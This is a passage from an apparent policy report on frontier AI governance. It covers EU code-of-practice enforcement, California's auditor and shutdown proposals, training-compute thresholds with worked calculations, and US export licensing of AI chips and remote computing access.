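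If a signatory changed "will not" to "may decide not to" in its framework, telling the AI Office within five days would satisfy the duty to notify, but the framework would still have to be state-of-the-art. The AI Office could argue that the weaker wording falls short of the code and that the company can no longer rely on the code for that part of its duties.

This protection may weaken if the whole industry lowers its standards together. The state of the art depends partly on what the leading developers do, and several of them have already loosened their commitments to pause. A regulator that wanted to keep the earlier standard would have to show that better practice exists even though no major company follows it.

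The Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to a model and order a recall (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Enforcement starts in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

The request for information is the mildest of these powers and probably the most useful for tracking changes to frameworks. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what information it wants and set a deadline, and it can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers. It can therefore make a developer explain a revision without first accusing it of breaking the law.

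### How the AI Office limited marginal-risk clauses

On 2 February 2026 the AI Office set up a taskforce of the code's signatories, which it chairs, to help them apply the code consistently. The taskforce lets the AI Office influence how developers use their frameworks without amending the code.

At the fourth meeting of the GPAI Signatory Taskforce, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office addressed the marginal-risk clauses that let developers relax safeguards in response to competitors. It told signatories that they should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

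Digital-Magazin (2026), a German trade publication, describes the position as somewhat stricter. It reports that the official account of the meeting, published on 3 August, requires strict evidence and procedures. The magazine concludes that pointing to a competitor is not enough, and adds that a developer must name the competing model and document which checks it will still carry out, though this may be the magazine's own advice and not the AI Office's wording. It also notes that the AI Office has not settled on a method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe, and without one, neither side can easily prove its case.

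The AI Office may have in mind the disclosure and approval steps in Anthropic's clause, or OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not increase, but the word "appropriate" lets it demand more. The statement has less force for Meta, which has not signed the code, although the Commission could take the same view of Meta's duties under the Act itself.

The experts who drafted the safety chapter anticipated this kind of guidance. In advice that ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu published with the text, they recommended reviewing the code regularly, for instance every two years, and making emergency updates only in very rare cases. Between reviews, they wanted the AI Office to keep providing guidance on how to comply. Guidance is quicker than a new drafting round, and the taskforce reached marginal-risk clauses within six months of its creation. But guidance is also less secure, since the AI Office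 can revise its view just as quickly and a court may disagree with it. The companies concerned sit on the taskforce, but the civil society groups that helped draft the code do not.

### California's approved auditors

California addressed outside verification again in 2026 with two laws. A.B. 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). S.B. 813 provides the standards that auditors will apply.

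The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed the bill on 1 July, before lawmakers finalised it. That version would have the state set up a seven-member commission by July 2027. Two members would come from businesses that develop or use AI, one large and one small. The others would be an academic expert on AI safety, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, the president of the state accountancy board, and the attorney general or a delegate.

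The commission would write minimum compliance standards, which set out what an AI system needs to comply with state law, and advanced safety standards, which describe a system that goes well beyond the minimum and follows the best emerging practice. It would review both at least once a year, and independent experts could submit their own advanced standards for evaluation.

Any registered auditor could check whether a system complies with state law. The state would designate some auditors as "independent verification organisations" to assess systems against the advanced standards, once they had shown that they could identify foreseeable risks and judge whether a developer had kept those risks at an appropriate level. The commission would develop procedures for suspending or deregistering auditors, for reasons such as conflicts of interest or false statements in their reports.

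An auditor who checked a frontier developer's compliance with S.B. 53 would mostly compare the developer's conduct with its own framework, so the developer would still choose the criteria. Under an advanced standard, the auditor would use criteria that the developer had not written.

The July version's weakness was that developers could ignore it. It created audit standards but no general duty to be audited, and it ruled out liability based solely on failing to meet a standard. Its effect would depend on whether customers, insurers or later laws required audits. Technology trade associations still opposed the bill, perhaps because a voluntary standard can easily become the basis for a compulsory one.

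Auditors may also depend too heavily on the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Registration can exclude an auditor with a financial stake in a developer, but this pressure remains as long as the developer decides which auditors to invite back.

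At least one developer now wants the law to go further. In 2024 Anthropic argued that legal requirements for outside testing should develop gradually, by trial and error. In June 2026 it proposed requiring developers of advanced systems to engage a qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer, would see its unredacted risk report, and would publish a review that included any disagreement about the level of risk. The committee's analysis quotes the proposal at length.

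The proposed review closely resembles the external review in Anthropic's own policy. A law based on the proposal would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a competitor that had never arranged such reviews, so the company has a commercial interest in it as well as a safety argument for it. But the law would also bind Anthropic, which could no longer drop the practice by amending its policy.

### State standards, so far only a proposal

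On 18 November 2026 Newsom released the recommendations he had ordered in September. The Government Operations Agency prepared them with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The recommendations have no legal force, and the powers described here will exist only if the legislature creates them.

The central recommendation directly addresses the objection to S.B. 53. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The baseline would still apply if a developer weakened its own framework.

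The report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, also proposes that the state license auditors and be able to withdraw the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. The state would consider assigning auditors to developers itself, which would relieve much of the pressure that Saurous described. Auditors would give the regulator their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), which relays an Anadolu Agency report.

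Several recommendations would reverse compromises in S.B. 53. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and report more kinds of incidents. Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection.

Others would give the state powers it has never had over AI. Officials could order a developer to shut down a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The developer could challenge the order in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but the order would apply in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance. Developers would have to show in advance that they could shut a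 model down, a requirement similar to one in S.B. 1047.

The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating their research. This would give the state an important decision that companies now make themselves. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, depends on its own estimate of how fast AI is progressing.

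Even a baseline set by the state would leave private bodies with much to decide. The licensed auditors would turn the standards into testing procedures, and the standards would refer to national and international standards, which hardly cover frontier AI yet. If the legislature used a general phrase such as "adequate safeguards", the auditors' tests would determine what it meant in practice. Like standards committees, the auditors would probably start from the developers' frameworks.

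Legislators could introduce bills based on the recommendations once they returned to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

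## Training-compute thresholds and how they are updated

The laws in California, New York and the EU leave developers to write much of their own safety norms, but lawmakers decide which developers the laws cover. They do this mainly with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. The two main figures, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, both date from 2023.

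### Why lawmakers count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that need oversight, because it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks and can be expressed as a number. Lawmakers can also apply a compute threshold before a model exists.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that early notice gives developers time to prepare. If a law's threshold were based on the number of users, a developer would learn only after release that the law covered its model, too late to train it more carefully.

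For a language model, the usual estimate is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

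6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but only about a third of California's 10^26. The result is realistic, since the Austrian regulator RTR puts Meta's Llama 3 405B, a model of almost the same size, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula has to be adjusted to count only those. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results, so the developer has to add that compute separately.

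If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the example would occupy 10,000 chips for about 104 days. The data centre's operator would notice a training run of this size, but the public might not. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. That list is almost certainly incomplete. It has no Anthropic model above 10^26, yet Anthropic has written a compliance document for laws of this kind, which suggests that it has crossed that threshold or expects to.

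A regulator without access to data centre records must rely largely on what developers report. *The California Report* warns that a rule may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it covers them, and cites an earlier New York AI policy as an example.

### The figures in law in late 2026

These are the main thresholds and the duties they trigger.

| Threshold | What it triggers | Who can change it |
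|---|---|---|
| EU: 10^23 FLOP, for a model with general uses | Technical documentation and a copyright policy | The Commission, by revising its guidelines |
| EU: more than 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California: more than 10^26 FLOP | Basic reports on new models, and incident reporting | The legislature |
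| California: the same, plus revenue above $500 million in the previous year | A published safety framework that the developer must follow | The legislature |
| New York: the same compute and revenue tests, from January 2027 | Similar duties to California's for large developers | The legislature |

The revenue test protects small companies from the heavier duties. Earlier bills tried to do this with a training-cost test. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 covered models above 10^26 FLOP only if the compute cost at least $100 million, and New York's RAISE Act began with the same test. Revenue is easier to check than the cost of one training run, but it is less closely related to what a model can do. A company with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell would fall below the revenue threshold, however powerful its model.

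The American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement, but state laws still use the threshold. CSIS calls it the reference point for most of the state bills and says it was also a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, although they settled on a figure ten times lower.

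### Who can change the numbers

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. A delegated act changes part of a law using a power that the law gives the Commission. The European Parliament and the Council do not have to pass it, but either can block it. The word "shall" makes updating the threshold a duty, but the Commission largely decides when an update is necessary.

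The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, without changing the threshold itself, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria include the size of the training data, benchmark results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The Commission may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), it appointed the panel's 60 experts only around the beginning of June 2026. That was ten months after the duties for these models began to apply.

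A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that the model should be exempt. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer must use the model's capabilities to show that it does not present a systemic risk. Showing that the company is small or the training was inefficient is not enough. If the Commission has designated a model individually, Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lets the provider ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons.

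California, by contrast, can change its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer only by passing a new act. S.B. 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes, with the first recommendations due by January 2027, but the legislature can ignore them.

An earlier draft of S.B. 53 treated small developers similarly. If the attorney general found that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, he would have had to propose a remedy to the legislature, but only a further law could have brought those developers under the Act. Lawmakers dropped even this provision. CSIS describes the procedure as slower but more democratic than the EU's. The provision would have partly answered Newsom's objection to S.B. 1047, that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense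 of security about smaller, specialised ones.

### Requests for change, but no change

Governments began asking the Commission to revise its figure well before the duties took effect on 2 August 2025. France wanted an update by that date, according to a government paper described in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI safety researcher, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

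Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study commissioned for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended reviewing the threshold at regular intervals, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They also proposed that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to a training run, before it starts.

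In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to an update, and tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months (Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) calls the threshold outdated). The amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July postponed other duties but left the threshold at 10^25.

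The Commission does not appear to have published even a draft delegated act since then, so requests from member states are the closest the EU has come to a formal proposal. California has not changed its threshold either, and the first official review is still to come.

Pressure on the Commission will probably grow. In September 2026 Bertin Martens, a fellow at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, predicted that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years and questioned how the AI Office could supervise them all, according to UDN's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*.

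### How a fixed number ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, through better model designs, data and training methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a constant factor each year, then:

Compute needed after t years = original compute ÷ (annual factor)^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, in three years. If it falls 6-fold a year, the same capability will take 10^26 ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. In both cases, a new model as capable as one that California's law covers today would fall below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

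Estimates of how fast compute requirements fall are uncertain. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is about a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Across that range, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take between 6.8 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in three years. At the slow end, the model would still be above the EU's threshold. Epoch's later estimates, which use benchmark scores, are higher, so a 6-fold annual fall is not an extreme assumption. These are also averages for the whole field, and a single new method can suddenly cut the compute needed for a particular ability by much more.

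This uncertainty makes it difficult to write a law that adjusts the threshold automatically. After three years, a schedule based on a 6-fold annual fall would set a threshold one-eighth as high as one based on a 3-fold annual fall. Lawmakers would have to choose a rate in advance or decide who can revise it.

Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, yet France and Germany want to raise it. Both positions make sense because they assume different purposes for the threshold. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger should fall as dangerous capabilities take less compute to achieve. But if the purpose is to mark the frontier, the threshold should rise as the leading developers use more compute, so that the heaviest duties stay with the few most advanced models. CSIS allows that models at 10^26 FLOP might prove safe in practice while the frontier moves to 10^27, or that smaller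 models might gain frontier capabilities.

The AI Act does not clearly choose between these purposes. Article 51 refers to "the state of the art", which suggests a threshold that moves with the most advanced models, but it also gives algorithmic improvements as a reason for amending the threshold, and those favour lowering it. It also mentions better hardware, which lets more developers reach 10^25 cheaply without making a model of that size any more dangerous. A higher threshold would give the AI Office fewer models to supervise, but the Office would have to rely more on individual designation to catch dangerous smaller models. Individual designation takes more staff time per model than applying a threshold, and LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) already described the Commission as under-resourced.

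### Distillation, fine-tuning and computation at the time of use

Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A model with 30 billion parameters that learns from 2 trillion tokens of those outputs needs about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute in the 400-billion-parameter example. It may acquire far more than a hundredth of the larger model's abilities, because the larger model has already done much of the learning. The total depends on whether one also counts the compute used to train the larger model, or at least to produce its outputs. *The California Report* warns that distillation and large-scale use of synthetic data complicate this accounting.

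A draft of New York's RAISE Act added a second tier for distilled models whose compute cost at least $5 million, probably in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025. CSIS thinks lawmakers removed the tier because other techniques might produce small, powerful models that the law would have missed.

A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute, whatever technique was used to train it, if the developer had also built more than $100 million worth of models, by compute cost, in the previous twelve months. This reflects how developers work. DeepSeek's final training run reportedly cost only about $6 million, but it followed hundreds of experiments. The test would still not cover a new company that distilled another developer's model on a small budget.

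Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, raises the question of who is responsible for the result. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a provider only if it uses enough compute. For models with systemic risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Most modifications use far less. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold, yet that could be enough to weaken the model's refusals of dangerous requests. The threshold spares thousands of ordinary businesses from duties meant for frontier developers, but it doesn't measure how much more dangerous a modification makes a model.

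Computation at the time of use is the hardest case for a training threshold, because the threshold counts none of it. Many models now give better answers if they can reason at length before replying or make many attempts and select the best. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a million tokens of reasoning from the 400-billion-parameter model take about 8 × 10^17 operations, and training took 45 million times as many. A user could use a thousand times as much computation on a difficult task, and perhaps get much better results, without changing the model's legal status.

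Extra computation at the time of use weakens the connection between a model's training compute and what someone can do with the model. Training compute still matters, since a better-trained model usually makes better use of the extra computation. *The California Report* lists the shift of compute from training to use among its reasons for not relying on the threshold alone.

The measure also works poorly across different kinds of model. Systems that work with images or biological sequences may need far less compute than a general language model, so they can fall below a single threshold even if they have a dangerous speciality. Biden's order partly allowed for this by setting a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. None of the thresholds in the table varies by kind of model in this way.

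### Capability thresholds

An alternative to compute thresholds is to regulate models by what they can do. Developers' own frameworks already work this way, and so, formally, does the AI Act. Under Article 51, a model belongs in the top tier if it has "high impact capabilities", and compute only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission is supposed to supplement the indicators and benchmarks used to judge capabilities. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission gave low priority to the criteria for designating models. Until it develops them, designation will depend mostly on compute.

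A capability threshold would match the danger that worries lawmakers more closely than a compute threshold does. It would cover a distilled model that could help someone build a weapon, and leave out a large but harmless one. But it is partly circular, because someone has to test a model thoroughly to find out whether the law requires thorough testing. The result also comes too late for the law to govern how the developer trained the model or protected it during training.

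Developers would also have a reason to test less thoroughly, because missing a capability would leave them with fewer duties. Regulators could order independent tests, but they would first need to agree on which tests to trust, and benchmarks often become too easy for new models within a year or two. *The California Report* suggests that government testing institutes and developers' own safety frameworks could help regulators agree. If regulators took their tests from those frameworks, developers would influence whether the law applies to them as well as what it requires.

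A threshold based on impact, such as the number of users, avoids these disputes. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For AI models, user numbers are available even later than capability test results, and a developer that lets anyone download its model may not know how many people use it. A user threshold would also miss models that a company uses only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

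### Regulating the company instead of the model

Lawmakers could instead base a company's safety duties on the overall scale of its AI work. The duties would cover every model it builds, including small, distilled and unreleased ones, and nobody would have to work out which training run crossed the threshold. This approach also suits the content of the rules, since much of a safety framework concerns how a company makes decisions, protects its systems and reports problems, which is not specific to one model.

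It is hard to choose a suitable measure for thresholds based on company size. *The California Report* advises against customary measures, such as the number of employees, because leading AI developers can be small by those standards. DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build an influential model. A revenue threshold, on the other hand, could cover a large bank or retailer that was only experimenting with AI.

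Total spending on AI development would be a better measure, and Michigan's $100 million test comes close to it. But spending is harder for outsiders to verify than revenue, and companies could dispute which salaries, failed experiments and shared computers to include. They might also split the work between related firms, although lawmakers can limit this by counting affiliates together, as California does for revenue. Like a compute threshold, a spending threshold would become outdated, since each dollar buys more capability every year.

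California's Act already combines the two approaches by setting thresholds for both compute and revenue. This excludes a bank that is only experimenting, but it also excludes any company that never trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, however many capable smaller models it builds.

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms because they do not claim that compute measures danger precisely. Heim and Koessler recommend using it to identify models that deserve further scrutiny. *The California Report* is more sceptical but similarly suggests that compute thresholds may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter. False alarms are tolerable if regulators can quickly exempt harmless models, as the EU's rebuttal procedure is meant to allow. Missing a dangerous model is more serious. The European Commission can designate such a model even if it falls below the EU threshold, while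 California would have to pass a law to cover one.

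## Licences for chips, computing power and models

A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold takes on extra duties, but it may still train and release the model. A licensing rule instead makes an act unlawful until an authority permits it. The United States requires licences to export advanced AI chips. Since November 2026 it has also required them for foreign data centres that use such chips to supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries. It has no general licensing requirement for AI models. For almost two years its rules required a licence to export model weights, but officials never enforced the requirement. China comes closest to licensing models, through a procedure it calls filing.

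### Permission and its near relatives

An authority that issues licences can refuse one, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Registration gives an authority less power. A company enters its name and some facts in an official list, and officials can normally reject the entry only if it is incomplete. Under a notification duty, a company must tell officials what it plans to do before doing it, and sometimes there is a waiting period. Certification is a finding, often by a private auditor, that a product or organisation meets a standard. A company without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may still sell AI systems, unless a law requires the certificate.

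A notification procedure can be close to a licence requirement if exporters have to wait for the government's answer. The US chip rules contain an exception that lets exporters send certain chips not meant for data centres to China by notifying the government. According to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024), they must wait 25 days, after which the government confirms that the exporter may use the exception and issues a licence number.

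### How a US export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues export licences for AI chips. Whether an exporter needs a licence and is likely to get one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the standard BIS applies to applications.

BIS gives controlled goods a classification number. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and the computers and servers that contain them come under 4A090. Whether a chip counts as advanced depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP):

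TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). Multiplying by the bit length lets BIS compare chips that use different number formats. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the speeds come from manufacturers' own performance claims. TPP therefore measures a chip's theoretical peak rather than its speed in use.

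BIS also sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Sending an H100 chip to a hospital in Beijing requires a licence, but sending one to a hospital in Germany ordinarily does not.

Whether an exporter needs a licence can depend more on who receives a chip than on where it is sent. If the German hospital belonged to a company with its headquarters in Shanghai, the exporter would need one. An exporter cannot protect itself by not asking about the recipient, because US rules treat being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it. The controls can still apply after a chip's first sale, when its owner moves it from one foreign country to another or hands it to someone else in the same country. They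 also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

BIS reviews each application under a published standard. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses the licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Case-by-case review starts from neither presumption. In January 2026, BIS moved certain advanced chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review with strict conditions (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). Exporters still needed a licence for the same chips, but by changing how it would judge applications, BIS had replaced a near-ban with supervised trade.

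### From October 2022 to the Diffusion Rule

The October 2022 controls applied to a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China, such as the A800, with slower connections. A year later, BIS dropped the connection test. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that a chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its size. The density limit was meant to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into an equally powerful system.

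The October 2023 rules extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), partly to stop companies from sending chips to China through third countries. They also covered companies anywhere in the world if their headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or an embargoed country.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the licence requirement for advanced chip exports from a list of countries to every destination, with some exceptions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes how the system would have worked. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could have received chips without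 a licence. BIS would have presumed approval for many other countries until they reached a cap, and presumed denial for the most sensitive countries. Small orders would have been exempt, up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s. A large cloud company could have obtained a single authorisation for data centres around the world if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

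| Rule | What needed a licence | Where |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips with high speed and fast connections | China |
| October 2023 | Chips above a limit on performance or performance density | 43 countries, and companies from embargoed countries anywhere |
| January 2025, main duties never enforced | Advanced chips, and the weights of the largest closed models | Worldwide, with exceptions |
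| November 2026 | Chips for data centres that supply much computing power to companies from embargoed countries | Worldwide outside the United States |
| November 2026, same rule | Advanced chips for any use | Five more countries, with an exception for American recipients |

### A licence for model weights

The Diffusion Rule also created the first US export licence specifically for AI models. It covered the weights of closed models (those whose weights have not been published) if training, including fine-tuning, had taken at least 10^26 operations. The licence controlled where developers could send the weights, but did not restrict training a model or releasing it within the United States.

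Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would have refused applications by default outside a list of allied countries. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) says the requirement also covered models trained abroad on American-controlled chips. BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria.

Under an exemption, a closed model needed no licence if a model with published weights had taken more compute to train. For example, if the largest open model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 could be exported without a licence, although it was twice the nominal threshold. The reasoning resembles that of developers' marginal-risk clauses, but the rule compared only compute, so a large, mediocre open model could have exempted a more capable closed model trained with less compute.

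Most of these duties were to start on 15 May 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025). Two days earlier, the Trump administration told enforcement officials not to apply them. Part of the objection was diplomatic. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) notes that Iceland, Israel and much of the EU were outside the group that could obtain chips freely.

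BIS kept the older controls, but companies disagreed about what those still covered. Reuters reported in May 2026 that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, "very likely at scale". Quartz (2026) cited a supply-chain source who put the number in the hundreds of thousands. BIS replied that the licence requirement had existed since 2023. If BIS is right, its announcement that it would not enforce one rule led buyers to disregard another, or gave them an excuse to.

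### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company in China that cannot buy an H100 chip may still be able to rent one. For example, it could pay a data centre in Malaysia for time on the chip, send its data over the internet and receive a trained model, all without the chip entering China. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule against this practice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later.

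Under the new rule, as National Law Review (2026) explains, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies from Macau or Group D:5. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips involved. For H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The limit is equivalent to 95 servers of eight chips each. Newer chips are faster, so it takes fewer of them to reach the limit. For Nvidia's B300, at about 54,000 TPP per chip, it takes 223. The limit is less than half the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders, and it applies to the computing power the data centre supplies to these customers, not to the size of a shipment.

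It is also low compared with what frontier training requires. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 758 of them would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 threshold in California's S.B. 53. BIS therefore controls much smaller projects than those that bring a developer under the California law.

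An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading work over several sites, because BIS counts linked sites together, even if they share work only through a digital connection. But the rule covers only data centres outside the United States, so by its terms it does not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Virginia.

### Looking through to the parent company

A customer's nationality depends on its ownership as well as its address. A Singaporean company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. BIS expects the chip seller to obtain the data centre's records on its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

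Indirect service counts too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a data centre whose customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company. The data centre may therefore have to understand the business of its customer's clients.

Suppose a Malaysian data centre already has 2,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to the Singaporean company. Those 800 chips total 800 × 15,832, or about 12.7 million TPP. The operator would need a licence for the rental even though the chips would not move, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. With 700 chips, the total would be about 11.1 million TPP, below the new limit.

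A much smaller arrangement can still break an older rule, as BIS reads it. If a Chinese company used 300 of a data centre's 500 H100s, those 300 chips would total less than 5 million TPP. But the company would be using 60% of the centre's computing power, and BIS considers chips exported for a data centre to be exported "for" any user with more than half of its computing power.

The new limit has one exception based on how chips are used. A data centre needs no licence if it provides the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software online shops use to suggest products, and the arrangement is reported to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

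### Five countries and ninety days

The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely than usual to end up with prohibited users. American companies and their subsidiaries can still receive chips there without a licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the quantities, the parties and their parent companies. For other recipients, BIS will consider how well the country's own export controls work and how closely its government cooperates on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list.

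Data centres that were already supplying restricted customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one, if they want to continue. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule leaves open what happens to a data centre that has applied but has no licence when the period ends. BIS will decide case by case and has not said which factors will count, so a data centre cannot easily predict whether it can keep its Chinese customers.

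The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including the country tiers, the caps and the licence for model weights. The repeal had little immediate effect because BIS had not been enforcing those provisions, but it meant that officials could no longer start. The government can still use export law against particular models, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026.

### Does BIS have the authority?

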